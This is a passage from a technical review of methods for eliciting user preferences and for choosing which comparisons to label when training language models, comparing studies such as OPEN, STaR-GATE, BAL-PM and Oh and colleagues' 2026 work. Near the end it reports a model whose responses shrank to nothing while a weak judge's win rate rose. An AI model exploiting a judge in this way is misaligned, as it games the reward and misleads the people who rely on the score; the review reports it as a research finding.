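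Handa and colleagues conclude that people's rankings are a poor guide to their preferences, and that methods based only on written specifications, such as prompts, may be less useful than methods that track weights. The first conclusion has good support, but some of the error came from using a ranking at all, since OPEN's predictions also got worse when the researchers kept the order of its weights and discarded their sizes. The second conclusion goes beyond what the experiment tested, because nobody wrote a prompt. A ranking leaves out how strong each preference is, but someone writing a paragraph can say that they love science and only occasionally read about food.

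Another group saw OPEN's comparisons as raw lists of features and had to interpret each option themselves. Predictions for this group were significantly worse than for people who saw GPT-4's wording and the headlines it invented. One participant reported being "thoroughly confused" before apparently working out the task.

Confusing wording can make a question reveal much less than expected. In the science-or-sport example, suppose the reader misreads the options and picks the wrong one a fifth of the time. The probability that the science lover picks science falls from 0.88 to about 0.73, and the expected gain falls from 0.47 bits to about 0.16. OPEN's calculation doesn't account for such mistakes, so the conclusions it produces from the answer would also be too confident.

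Participants found OPEN's questions no more mentally demanding than those of the other methods. Some who answered GPT-4's open-ended questions complained that they were repetitive, and one felt that the chatbot had "its own 'agenda'". People who answered GPT-4's comparisons thought at first that the questions had covered their preferences well, but were much less satisfied after seeing the test articles. In the GATE study, people who wrote prompts were overconfident in the same way.

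### Beyond a fixed list of topics

OPEN can learn only the preferences that its ten features can express. Our reader loves tennis and ignores other sports, but the list has a single entry for sports and recreation, and no weight on it can predict that she will say yes to Wimbledon and no to college football. More questions can't fix this, because every answer about sports affects the same weight. The model also adds up the weights, so it can't represent a reader who loves political satire but doesn't care for politics or comedy separately. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one subject area, used a fixed list of features and only asked users to compare options.

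*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) works without the list. To learn about somebody's taste in films, a language model writes varied paragraphs, each describing one possible person's tastes, and discards any that clash with the answers so far. It then proposes several multiple-choice questions and estimates how the person in each paragraph would answer them. A question's expected information gain is the entropy of the predicted answers pooled across all the paragraphs, minus the average entropy of the predicted answers for a single paragraph. This is the same subtraction as 1 − 0.53 in the science-or-sport example.

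Several earlier methods used only the first of these two terms and looked for questions with unpredictable answers. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of asking about ice cream to learn about films. People's answers would vary a lot, but the questioner would learn nothing about films from them. In the film experiment, a version of BED-LLM with only the first term did no better than prompting the model to ask an informative question.

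The full method produced better film recommendations than prompting, but the advantage was much smaller than in the guessing game Twenty Questions. There, it raised GPT-4o's success rate from 45% to 93% when the target was an animal. When GPT-4o saw the same candidate questions but chose between them by its own judgement, it succeeded 70% of the time. Tastes are harder to identify than animals because their boundaries are fuzzier and the answers are less predictable. In the film experiment, a language model answered the questions and rated the recommendations using 200 written profiles, so the result doesn't show that people would notice the difference.

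Multiple-choice answers keep the calculation manageable because the method can list every possible reply. *CLAIM* (2026) handles free-text clarifying questions by simulating the user's reply. It picks the question whose simulated reply most reduces disagreement among several language models about the answer to the user's request. The result depends heavily on whether the simulated reply resembles what the user would have said.

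*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) presents the kind of combination that Handa and colleagues had suggested. The system starts from OPEN's method but can also read free text. If an investor writes "I love volatility", a language model identifies the relevant preferences, and the system adjusts the same weights that it updates after a comparison. It can also add new preferences during the conversation. Tiwari and colleagues criticise OPEN for letting a language model invent the features, which may not predict real decisions. They base their own features on investment data and a survey of investors.

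They tested the system on five simulated investors and 75 portfolios. They scored it by regret, the value an investor loses by getting the recommended portfolio instead of the best one.

| Questions asked | OPEN | GUIDE with comparisons only | Full GUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.678 | 0.279 | 0.278 |
| 5 | 0.560 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| 15 | 0.455 | 0.027 | 0.081 |

GUIDE did far better than OPEN, but a version of GUIDE that asked only comparison questions did almost as well as the full version in the early turns and better by the end. Most of the improvement therefore came from better starting beliefs and the ability to find new preferences, and the wider range of question types added little. The comparison with OPEN was uneven because OPEN used GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, while GUIDE used Claude Opus 4.7, a more capable model from Anthropic.

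Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, also found that the model of the user mattered more than the choice of question. OPEN's prior treats the ten weights as unrelated. Their method, CAPE, learns from other people's profiles which preferences tend to go together, for example that people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too, so one answer can change its predictions about preferences the user was never asked about. With simulated users, five carefully chosen questions did about as well as six random ones. When the researchers removed the learned links between preferences, extra questions barely improved on assuming that everyone had average preferences.

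### Whether newer models need the calculation

A better language model might ask good questions without anyone calculating their value. The models in the BED-LLM experiments date from 2024, and the prompted model that CAPE beat was the small Llama-3.1-8B, so neither result shows whether current models need that calculation.

Tiwari and colleagues compared GUIDE with stronger competitors, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Opus 4.7, each asking either open-ended questions or comparisons without a separate statistical model. GUIDE reached its lowest regret sooner for two of the five investors and was competitive for the other three. It also started with the survey data, so its lead on those two investors can't be credited to the information-gain calculation alone.

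*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly by having language models play a version of Battleship in which a player can ask yes-or-no questions about hidden ships before firing. In one condition, the model proposed up to ten questions and a program picked the one with the highest expected information gain. GPT-4o's share of redundant questions, whose answers couldn't reveal anything new, fell from 14.6% to 1.2% with this help. GPT-5, a newer model, rarely asked redundant questions even without it, and its play did not improve significantly when the program chose its questions or its shots.

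When the program only improved the questions of the weaker models, GPT-4o and Llama-4-Scout (a smaller model from Meta), their shots became only slightly more accurate. Their accuracy rose much more when the program also worked out what the answers implied and chose where to fire. OPEN showed the same pattern with news articles, where GPT-4 learned less from well-chosen comparisons than the statistical model did.

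So the calculation probably matters less for the strongest models, at least when the possibilities are as clear as a board's layout. Tastes are a harder test, because no program can list every possible reader the way it can list possible boards. Cost may still be a reason to keep the calculation when a model could manage without it. With the program choosing questions, shots and when to ask, Llama-4-Scout beat GPT-5 in 67% of simulated match-ups at about 1% of the price. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) reduces cost differently, by training a language model to imitate a system that calculates information gain, so that the heavy computation happens once, before any user arrives.

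## Training models to ask, and deciding when a question is worth asking

Language models often guess what a user means instead of asking. Zhang, Knox and Choi, in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that the way developers collect preference labels causes this. Labellers judge a response by the conversation so far, when a question has not yet helped the user but a plausible guess looks like a finished answer. They propose simulating the turns that would follow and basing the label on those.

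### Rewarding questions by the answers they lead to

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) had applied a similar idea to personal preferences, using three language models. The questioner, Mistral-7B-Instruct, gets a request such as "What type of wine goes best with steak?" and asks the user about it. A larger model, Mixtral-8x7B, plays the user from a written persona that the questioner can't see. GPT-4, the oracle, is given both the persona and the request, and writes an answer to suit that person. The dataset has 25,500 pairs of personas and requests, drawn from only 110 personas and 550 requests.

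For each training pair, the questioner holds ten conversations with the simulated user, each with up to three questions. The researchers then calculate the probability that the original, untrained questioner would give the oracle's answer after reading each conversation, and keep the conversation that makes this answer most probable. If a vegetarian asks for a pasta recipe, for example, a conversation about her diet should make the oracle's vegetarian recipe more probable than a conversation about her saucepans would. They train the original model on the questions in the conversations they kept, then use the improved questioner to produce the next round of conversations.

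Training on questions alone made the model lose the ability to answer, so it kept asking questions. Andukuri and colleagues fixed this by ending each training conversation with a response from the questioner itself. Training on the oracle's answers instead taught the model to make things up, because those answers used facts about the persona that the conversation hadn't revealed.

GPT-4 preferred the response from the model trained for two rounds to the original model's response on 72% of held-out tasks, where 50% would mean no difference. Both models had questioned the simulated user first, so the result shows an improvement over an untrained questioner, but not whether asking questions works better than a written prompt.

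Training seems to have improved the model's use of the answers more than its questions. When the original model wrote the final responses from both sets of conversations, the preference rate for the trained model's conversations reached only 57%, and it fell back to 50% after the third round. Dou and Liu found a larger role for the questions in TO-GATE, which also trains the model to avoid the worst of every ten conversations. Removing the training on questions lowered the preference rate by 5.65 percentage points, compared with 2.15 points for removing the training on final responses.

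Dou and Liu also retested STaR-GATE and found that GPT-4 preferred STaR-GATE's response 82% of the time when it came first and 66% when it came second. The average of 74% is close to the original result, which Andukuri and colleagues obtained by randomising the order. But the 16-point gap shows that order affects GPT-4's judgements, which makes them a crude measure of which response is better.

The oracle's answers are a bigger worry. One persona, an astrophysicist called Zara, likes sailing and receives mysterious letters, and GPT-4's model answer to her question about preparing for a job interview mentions both. Training on such answers rewards a questioner for uncovering these details, whether or not a real applicant would want them in her interview advice.

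### Removing and restoring a profile

*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to produce training questions by working backwards from a complete profile. The profiles describe people's film tastes, and a language model wrote them from those people's rating histories. Google's Gemini 2.0 sorts the entries in each profile from general to specific and writes a question for each. The method then deletes the answers from the profile one at a time, starting with the most specific, until none are left.

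Suppose a profile says that someone likes action films, silly humour and Steven Spielberg. The method deletes Spielberg first, which gives one training example: given a profile with action films and silly humour, ask about directors. Deleting silly humour gives a second example, and deleting action films gives the last, in which the profile is empty and the question is about genres. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 7B, a small open-weight model from Google, on these pairs of profiles and questions. At test time, the model starts with an empty profile and can ask a simulated user up to ten questions.

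Fine-tuning increased the overlap in wording between the rebuilt profile and the true one, raising ROUGE from 0.40 to 0.68 and BLEU from 0.28 to 0.49 (both are standard scores for overlap between texts). The model also learned to ask about genres and decades before directors and special effects.

These are large gains, but the test profiles have the same kinds of headings as the training profiles. A model could improve a good deal by learning which headings to expect, and this would help less with a person whose tastes don't fit them. The researchers also didn't test whether the rebuilt profiles led to better film recommendations. The questioner scored lower when an untuned Gemini model played the user, because that model sometimes failed to find answers that were in the profile.

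### How often models find a hidden preference

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests models without special training. In its benchmark, an assistant plays Twenty Questions, answers a personal question such as where to eat in Mumbai, or summarises a text for a particular reader. GPT-4o plays the user. In the last two tasks, the user has up to three hidden preferences and reveals them only when asked. After every turn the assistant attempts the task, and a second copy of GPT-4o judges whether the result satisfies all the preferences. The conversation stops at the first success.

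The assistants were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all small models from 2023 and 2024. The table gives the range across models and topics.

| Task | Success rate | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty Questions, topic known | 62–95% | 6.6–13.1 of 20 |
| Twenty Questions, topic unknown | 7–97% | 8.3–19.7 of 20 |
| Personal question, one preference | 53–100% | 1.8–6.7 of 10 |
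| Personal question, three preferences | 17–93% | 2.3–9.1 of 10 |
| Summary, two preferences | 53–93% | 2.7–6.6 of 10 |
| Summary, three preferences | 44–93% | 3.0–7.5 of 10 |

The abstract reports success rates of 32% to 98%, but several results for individual topics are well below that range. With three preferences, every model succeeded at least 87% of the time on medical questions, but none did better than 50% on shopping. Failed conversations count as taking the maximum number of turns, so the average turn counts partly reflect failures.

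In the Mumbai example, the hidden preference was to avoid spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, then the type of restaurant, then dietary restrictions, and had the answer in three turns. Qwen followed up on the user's interest in Indian food by asking about regions, local dishes and festivals, and did not ask about dietary restrictions until its fifth question. Failing to ask was a less common error than learning a preference and then forgetting it or applying it only in part. This fits the finding that STaR-GATE's training helped most with using the answers.

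The scoring is generous in that an assistant gets up to ten attempts and is told when to stop, whereas a real assistant has to decide for itself when it knows enough. The judge, GPT-4o, followed its instructions in only 74% of conversations, according to a majority vote of three Claude models.

### What a question costs

Questions were free in all these experiments, up to a fixed limit. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2025), in *When to Ask a Question*, model the decision with a price on each one. A user has n yes-or-no preferences. The assistant asks about k of them and guesses the rest, getting B wrong. The value to the user is

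U = n − c·k − B

where c is the cost of answering a question, and a wrong guess costs 1.

Suppose our reader asks for a morning news summary without saying whether to include sport. A wrong guess counts as a loss of 1 for her, and having to answer a question counts as a loss of 0.3. If 60% of readers want sport, including it by default has an expected loss of 0.4, so the assistant should ask. If 80% want it, the expected loss is only 0.2, so the assistant should guess. The break-even point is 70%, and it rises when wrong guesses matter more. If a wrong guess counted as a loss of 3, guessing would have an expected loss of 0.6 even when 80% of readers want sport, so the assistant should ask.

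One answer can also improve guesses about a user's other preferences. Park and colleagues represent this with two groups of users who have opposite tastes. One group of travellers might like museums and historical sites while the other likes restaurants and cafés, though each person occasionally departs from their group's pattern.

In an example with ten preferences and two equally large groups, each person has a 10% chance of departing from their group's pattern on any given preference. Without asking a question, the assistant gets half of its guesses wrong on average. After one answer, it can guess that the other nine preferences follow the pattern of the group that the answer fits. Each guess is right if the preference it asked about and the one it is guessing both fit the person's group, or if both depart from it. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the expected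 number of wrong guesses falls from 5 to 1.62. The table continues the calculation.

| Questions | Expected wrong guesses | Value if c = 1 | Value if c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 1.62 | 7.38 | 8.08 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 6.56 | 7.96 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 6.14 | 8.24 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 5.27 | 8.07 |

When the penalty for asking a question equals the penalty for a wrong guess, one question is enough. When it is 0.3 times as large, three questions are best, even though the second alone lowers the value. If the first two answers conflict, the assistant can only guess at random until a third breaks the tie. An assistant that stopped as soon as the next question's benefit was smaller than its penalty would therefore stop too early.

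Shared patterns can also make it better not to ask. If 90% of users belong to one group, assuming that everyone does gives an average value of 8.20, while asking one question with a penalty of 1 gives 7.38. But for someone in the smaller group, nine out of ten guesses would then be wrong on average. Asking is also a poor choice when the patterns are weak. With equal groups and a 40% chance of departing from the pattern, asking one question with the same penalty lowers the value from 5 to 4.68.

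Park and colleagues tried the model on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counting each person's top two as likes. With c at 0.3, asking four questions gave the highest average value. As they gave more weight to the users with the worst results, the best number of questions rose to nine and then ten. A designer who looks only at average satisfaction will probably ask too few questions to serve people with unusual tastes.

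The model assumes that the assistant knows how preferences are distributed, that every question burdens every user equally, and that every answer is correct. But answers can be wrong, as some participants' answers about email addresses were in the GATE study.

### Asking only about what matters

The same reasoning gives any question a score, called its value of information. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the expected value of the best action after the answer, minus the value of the best action now. For the news summary with a 60% default, the assistant has a 0.6 chance of being right without asking and is sure to be right after asking, so the question is worth 0.4 before subtracting any penalty for asking.

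Expected information gain, by contrast, counts any reduction in uncertainty about the user's preferences, however little it affects the result. M R and colleagues give the example of a picture of a family at breakfast. The assistant may be equally unsure about the food and the wood of the table, but if the picture is for a furniture catalogue, it should ask about the table.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* applies this calculation during the conversation, without any training. On a benchmark of household tasks, the method satisfied users' preferences 13–15% better than a model fine-tuned to ask, while asking a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct the assistant after it had acted, the method sometimes acted without asking first.

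Letting users correct a draft also helped in the latent-preference benchmark. In one version of the summary task, the simulated user could comment on a draft after each turn instead of answering the question, and GPT-4o-mini's success rate on patents rose from 64% to 100%. Tsaknakis and colleagues think real users would rarely make this effort. This may be too pessimistic for short drafts, since participants in the GATE study found judging examples one of the easiest tasks.

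### Simulated users and real ones

STaR-GATE, TO-GATE, the profile method and the latent-preference benchmark all used language models to play the user. Park and colleagues used real people's rankings, but nobody answered their questions. A simulated user has a written list of preferences, reports them consistently and doesn't tire of questions, whereas a real user may not know the answer, give a wrong one, or leave after the second question. Results from simulated users therefore probably make long questioning look better than it is.

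*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated users with real people in customer service. AI agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, but most simulated users produced higher rates, up to 77.8%. The simulated customers offered all the relevant information at the start and stayed cooperative when the agent made mistakes. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between real users and 24 simulated ones in coding and writing tasks.

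Such gaps can cancel the benefit of training. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the results. The copy trained with a model that was only told to play a user won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained assistant, no better than chance. The copy trained with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58.1%. Giving the role-playing model varied personas helped on an automated test but didn't close the gap, and neither did using a larger role-playing model.

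This study covered general conversation, so it doesn't show that STaR-GATE's questioner would fail with people. But STaR-GATE used the same kind of role-playing user, and Andukuri and colleagues tested their questioner only on other simulated users. The questioner's preference rate fell to 65% with one of these users and peaked at 62% with another.

*CollabLLM* (2025) had a better result. Its training also used simulated conversations, and in a study with 201 people it raised user satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time users spent by 10.4%. The model learned to offer suggestions as well as to ask about users' intentions, so these gains can't be attributed to the questions alone.

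M R and colleagues provide the closest human test of training a model to ask. They broke detailed image descriptions into separate facts, hid some of them and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant, based on the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, questioned a simulated user who had the full description, and its reward was the share of hidden facts it recovered. Some simulated users ran out of patience, and the number of hidden facts varied, so the assistant couldn't rely on asking a fixed number of questions.

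In a preregistered study, 76 people then used the assistants in 456 sessions, writing their own requests and deciding when to stop. Their images matched a reference image significantly better with the trained assistant than with the untrained one, after significantly fewer questions and in less time.

Role-playing failed in Suh and colleagues' experiment, but a simulated user worked here, probably because it only had to report facts from a description and the reward depended on whether the assistant recovered them. Suh and colleagues found the largest differences between their simulated users in open-ended work such as creative writing, and no significant difference in mathematics or coding. The reference image also made the task easier for the human participants, because it showed them what they were supposed to want. A person choosing an image for her own wall has no reference, and may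 not know whether she minds what the table is made of until somebody asks.

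## Selecting which comparisons to label when training a language model

Developers who train language models on pairwise comparisons need far more labels than any one user would give. Researchers used just under 100,000 human comparisons to train one model to summarise texts. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, calculate that 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each, would take one person over four years of full-time work. Active preference learning tries to reduce the number of labels needed by choosing which pairs of responses to label.

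### The labelling loop

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, add a selection step to DPO. Their loop works like this:

1. Draw a few thousand prompts at random.
2. Have the current model write two responses to each prompt.
3. Score every pair by how useful its label should be.
4. Get labels for the 128 pairs with the highest scores.
5. Train the model on all the labels so far, starting again from its original weights.
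6. Repeat until the labelling budget runs out.

Random sampling skips the third step and labels any 128 pairs. Because the model writes new responses in every round, nobody can label the pairs in advance.

There are four main ways to score a pair. One favours prompts where the model is uncertain and might give many different responses. Another favours pairs where the model predicts that people will strongly prefer one response. A third favours pairs where the model rates the two responses about equally. The last favours prompts unlike those already labelled, so that the labels spread across topics. The active learner in the GATE study used only this last method.

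Muldrew and colleagues calculate the predicted difference as the gap between the rewards that DPO implies for the two responses. These rewards depend on how far the trained model has moved from the original. In the first round the two models are identical, so every predicted difference is zero and the rule can't distinguish between pairs. To measure uncertainty about a prompt, they sample eight responses and average the negative logarithms of their probabilities. This average is high when no single response is very likely.

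### Near-ties and large differences

Near-ties and large differences are opposite choices, yet a label can teach the model a lot in either case. Suppose the model gives response A a probability p of beating response B. Apart from a factor that depends on the two texts, DPO pushes the model towards A by 1 − p if the labeller picks A, and towards B by p if the labeller picks B. If a share s of labellers would pick A, the average push towards A is

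s(1 − p) − (1 − s)p = s − p

| Pair | Model's probability for A (p) | Share of people who pick A (s) | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie, people have a clear preference | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 towards A |
| Near-tie, people are split | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Large difference, model is right | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Large difference, model is wrong | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.88 towards B |

Labels are most useful where the model is most wrong, but nobody knows where that is before collecting them. Choosing pairs of responses that the model scores almost equally makes sense if people have preferences the model has missed, while choosing pairs that it scores very differently makes sense if the model is sometimes confidently wrong.

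Labelling pairs with large predicted differences is of little use if the model's confidence is accurate. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) cites evidence that the accuracy of preference models roughly follows the Bradley–Terry formula. If that held for the model used to select pairs, it would favour the wrong response only about 2% of the time when it predicted a difference of 4, and nearly every label would confirm its prediction. Muldrew and colleagues expect large differences to help early in training, when many predictions are still wrong, and they found many confident errors among the pairs their rule selected.

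The two rules are easy to mix up. *CoAct* (2026) uses the Muldrew method as a baseline but describes it as selecting the pairs with the lowest certainty, when the original selects those with the highest. If the code follows that description, the baseline's results are evidence about selecting near-ties rather than about the Muldrew method.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for a modified version of near-tie selection. Their aim is to predict which response people prefer in every pair, so the size of the preference doesn't matter. They put a confidence interval around each estimated difference. If the whole interval is above zero or below it, the winner is already fairly certain, however wide the interval is. If the interval includes zero, more labels would help. Their simpler method labels the pair with the highest value of

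half-width of the interval − |estimated difference|

In an invented example, the first of three pairs has an estimated difference of 2.0 and a half-width of 1.5, so its interval runs from 0.5 to 3.5 and its score is 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.5. The second has an estimate of 0.1 and a half-width of 0.4, so its score is 0.3. The third has an estimate of 0.6 and a half-width of 1.2, so its score is 0.6. A rule based only on uncertainty would select the first pair, although its winner is already clear. A rule based only on closeness to a tie would select the second, although there is little left to learn about it. Zhao and Jun's rule selects the third because it has the highest score.

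This method was tested on Anthropic's dataset of comparisons between chatbot responses. Only a scoring layer on top of a small, fixed language model was trained, using 50 new labels at a time. Over 50 runs, the method predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random sampling and four other baselines. Selecting purely for near-ties improved accuracy slowly at first but eventually did about as well.

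Near-tie selection can also fail badly. In a test with artificial data, 40 of the 100 pairs had small differences that all depended on the same feature. Pure near-tie selection used most of its labels on those 40, so the model learned little about the rest and could predict far fewer pairs with confidence than it could under the other methods.

### Human labels for summaries

Gleave and Irving had already tested choosing near-ties, using human labels. They trained a reward model on people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. At each step, the system drew 16 comparisons at random and chose one to label, up to a total of 4,096. Over five runs, choosing the nearest tie did not significantly improve on choosing at random.

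They suspected that many near-ties were close because people disagreed about them, in which case another label would mostly add noise. To find pairs that were close only because the model hadn't learned enough, they trained several reward models and looked for pairs on which the models disagreed.

Suppose the reward models' average prediction is 0.5 for each of two pairs. For the first pair, every model predicts 0.5, so the expected information gain from a label is zero. For the second, half of the models predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1, so the expected gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. A rule that selects near-ties would rank the two pairs equally.

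Choosing the pairs on which reward models disagreed most didn't beat random sampling either. To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with those of a model trained on the full dataset, so they knew the true probability behind every label. They then checked whether the reward models disagreed most where their predictions were worst. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean that ranking the pairs by disagreement also ranked them by error. All the reward models had started from the same language model, and Gleave and Irving think this made them too similar for their disagreement to show where their predictions were wrong.

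Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, cite this study as finding no benefit from selection, and they also blame poor uncertainty estimates. They add that pairs are usually labelled in batches, and that the highest-scoring pairs in a batch may all teach the model the same thing. This is likely with the Reddit dataset, because its roughly 93,000 training comparisons cover only about 14,000 prompts. When they selected pairs by disagreement alone, only about 70% of the prompts in each batch were distinct.

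Their method, BAL-PM, adds a term for spread:

score = information expected from the label + β × spread of the labelled prompts

The spread term is higher for a prompt whose internal representation in the language model is far from those of the prompts already selected. The weight β balances the two terms. BAL-PM updates the spread term after adding each pair to a batch, so a second pair about the same post gets a lower score.

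BAL-PM selected comparisons of Reddit summaries to label. It needed about 33% fewer of these labels than random sampling to predict people's preferences equally well on Reddit posts, and about 68% fewer to do so on news articles. Melo and colleagues used the news dataset, which has only 2,284 comparisons, to test how the trained model handled unfamiliar material, so the 68% doesn't show how many labels would be saved by selecting news articles to label.

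Choosing by disagreement alone gave no benefit on Reddit posts, in line with Gleave and Irving's result, but it did help on news. Both terms in BAL-PM's score contributed to its performance. The saving on Reddit posts was about the same when the researchers replaced the underlying 7-billion-parameter language model with models of 70 billion and 140 billion parameters.

This is good evidence that choosing which comparisons to label can reduce the number of human labels needed to train a model that predicts preferences. Melo and colleagues didn't use that model to train a language model, so they don't show whether the language model's responses would be as good with fewer labels.

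### Machine labels for language models

Muldrew and colleagues trained language models directly, using GPT-4 instead of human labellers. One model, with about 800 million parameters, learned to complete film reviews positively, and another of about the same size learned to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 also judged the results. The win rate is the share of test prompts on which it preferred the trained model's review to the original model's, or the trained model's summary to one written by a person. The table gives average win rates over nine runs, with standard errors.

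| Task | Labels | Random | Large differences | Uncertain prompts, then large differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256 | 0.76 ± 0.008 | 0.82 ± 0.005 | 0.81 ± 0.007 |
| Film reviews | 768 | 0.88 ± 0.004 | 0.90 ± 0.004 | 0.92 ± 0.005 |
| Summaries | 256 | 0.55 ± 0.010 | 0.56 ± 0.012 | 0.55 ± 0.010 |
| Summaries | 512 | 0.56 ± 0.012 | 0.60 ± 0.009 | 0.59 ± 0.010 |

On film reviews, the combined rule reached a win rate of 0.89 with 512 labels, and random sampling reached about the same rate with 768. Choosing uncertain prompts without considering predicted differences was little better than random sampling. Muldrew and colleagues recommend selecting by large predicted differences alone, because the combined rule needs extra computation and helped on only one of the tasks.

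*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the combined rule on newer models and got a much less favourable result. The researchers trained four models with 1.7 billion to 7 billion parameters, and covered three tasks: avoiding harmful responses, being helpful and following general instructions. The judges were three reward models (DeBERTa, Skywork and Beaver) and three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers included DeBERTa as a deliberately weak judge, to see what happens when training exploits a judge's mistakes.

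The full results cover 27 combinations of model, task and judge. Selection had the higher average win rate in 10 of them and random sampling in 17, including all six with GPT-5 judges.

Oh and colleagues also used seven standard benchmarks to check whether training damaged the models' general abilities. The table shows some of the results, with standard deviations over three runs. Win rates compare each model with its starting point, so 0.5 means no improvement. Benchmark changes are in percentage points.

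| Model, task and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, harmlessness, Beaver | 0.549 ± 0.199 | 0.759 ± 0.202 | −9.55 ± 15.90 | +0.06 ± 0.36 |
| Gemma-2B, harmlessness, DeBERTa | 0.789 ± 0.323 | 0.974 ± 0.004 | −12.35 ± 14.08 | −0.39 ± 0.84 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | 0.851 ± 0.012 | 0.664 ± 0.010 | +0.48 ± 0.30 | +0.71 ± 0.17 |
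| Llama-3.2-3B, instructions, DeBERTa | 0.807 ± 0.020 | 0.439 ± 0.341 | +1.11 ± 0.57 | −9.42 ± 18.90 |
| Gemma-2B, instructions, Skywork | 0.530 ± 0.031 | 0.560 ± 0.105 | −9.63 ± 17.11 | −9.40 ± 16.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions, GPT-5 | 0.547 ± 0.001 | 0.490 ± 0.009 | +0.09 ± 0.10 | +0.05 ± 0.03 |

Selection helped most clearly when Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness, where it prevented large losses of ability. The spread of the results under random sampling suggests that only some of those runs collapsed. With the Beaver judge, for example, one run that lost 28 points and two that lost almost nothing would produce nearly the reported average and standard deviation. Three runs are too few to estimate how often collapse happens. Selection did not reliably prevent it. It seems to have caused a collapse in Llama-3.2-3B that random sampling avoided, and Gemma-2B collapsed under both methods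 when it was trained to follow instructions.

The win rates can also be misleading. In one example, Gemma-2B's responses shrank from an average of about 206 characters to nothing during training, while their win rate under the Beaver judge rose above 0.70, presumably because an empty response is harmless. High win rates from DeBERTa and Beaver are therefore weak evidence for either method. The GPT-5 results, in which no model collapsed, consistently favour random sampling.

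Selection also made one cycle of choosing data and updating the model take about 20.2 times as long, 180.93 seconds instead of 8.95. The selection rule needs extra candidate responses and has to score them all.

### Whether the results conflict

The studies differ in several ways that could explain their results.

| Study | What it trained | Selection rule | Source of labels | Result against random |
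|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Reward model | Near-ties; disagreement | People | No significant gain |
| Melo and colleagues | Preference model | Disagreement and spread | People | 33% fewer labels on Reddit posts |
| Muldrew and colleagues | Language model | Large differences, with or without uncertain prompts | GPT-4 | Win rate 1–6 points higher |
| Oh and colleagues | Language model | Uncertain prompts, then large differences | Reward models and GPT-5 | No consistent gain |

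BAL-PM's success is compatible with the 2026 result. BAL-PM chose from a fixed pool containing many comparisons of summaries of the same posts, so avoiding repetition reduced the number of labels needed. The models in the 2026 experiments wrote new responses throughout training, and Oh and colleagues suggest that a random sample of these was already varied enough. They tested only one selection rule, and it had no term favouring variety. A better preference model may also fail to produce a better language model, and Zhao and Jun leave this question open.

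The disagreement between Muldrew and colleagues and Oh and colleagues is harder to explain, since both used the same kind of rule to train language models. One possibility is that selection helps mainly when labels are scarce. Muldrew and colleagues used at most 768 labels, while Oh and colleagues used 10,000 preference pairs in each setting. On film reviews, the advantage of selecting pairs with large differences shrank from 6 points at 256 labels to 2 points at 768, but on summaries it grew from 1 point at 256 labels to 4 at 512. The two studies also trained their models differently. Muldrew and colleagues restarted from the original weights after every batch, while Oh and colleagues kept updating the same model.

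Oh and colleagues think that modern models already know so much that they need little steering, which leaves less for selection to improve. This may be true when training the language model itself. But BAL-PM's saving didn't shrink with much larger language models, so a stronger starting model doesn't always remove the benefit of selection. The largest model in the 2026 study had 7 billion parameters, and the result could differ for the much larger models that companies deploy.

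Neither study of language models measured human effort, because machines provided all the labels. The 20.2-fold increase in time amounts to about 172 extra seconds of computing per cycle. If a person took five minutes over each comparison, as Gleave and Irving assume, saving one human label per cycle would save more time than selection adds. The overhead is therefore a good reason to avoid selection when a fast reward model provides the labels, but a weak one when people do. Selection would still have to save labels, and the 2026 experiments give little reason to expect this rule to do so.

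Developers may be able to use far fewer labels if they change more than the selection rule. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that matched ordinary training on 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. The method chooses comparisons using estimates of the reward model's uncertainty, updates both the reward model and the language model as labels arrive, and adds a small positive nudge to each training signal. The tenfold reduction is the result of these changes combined.

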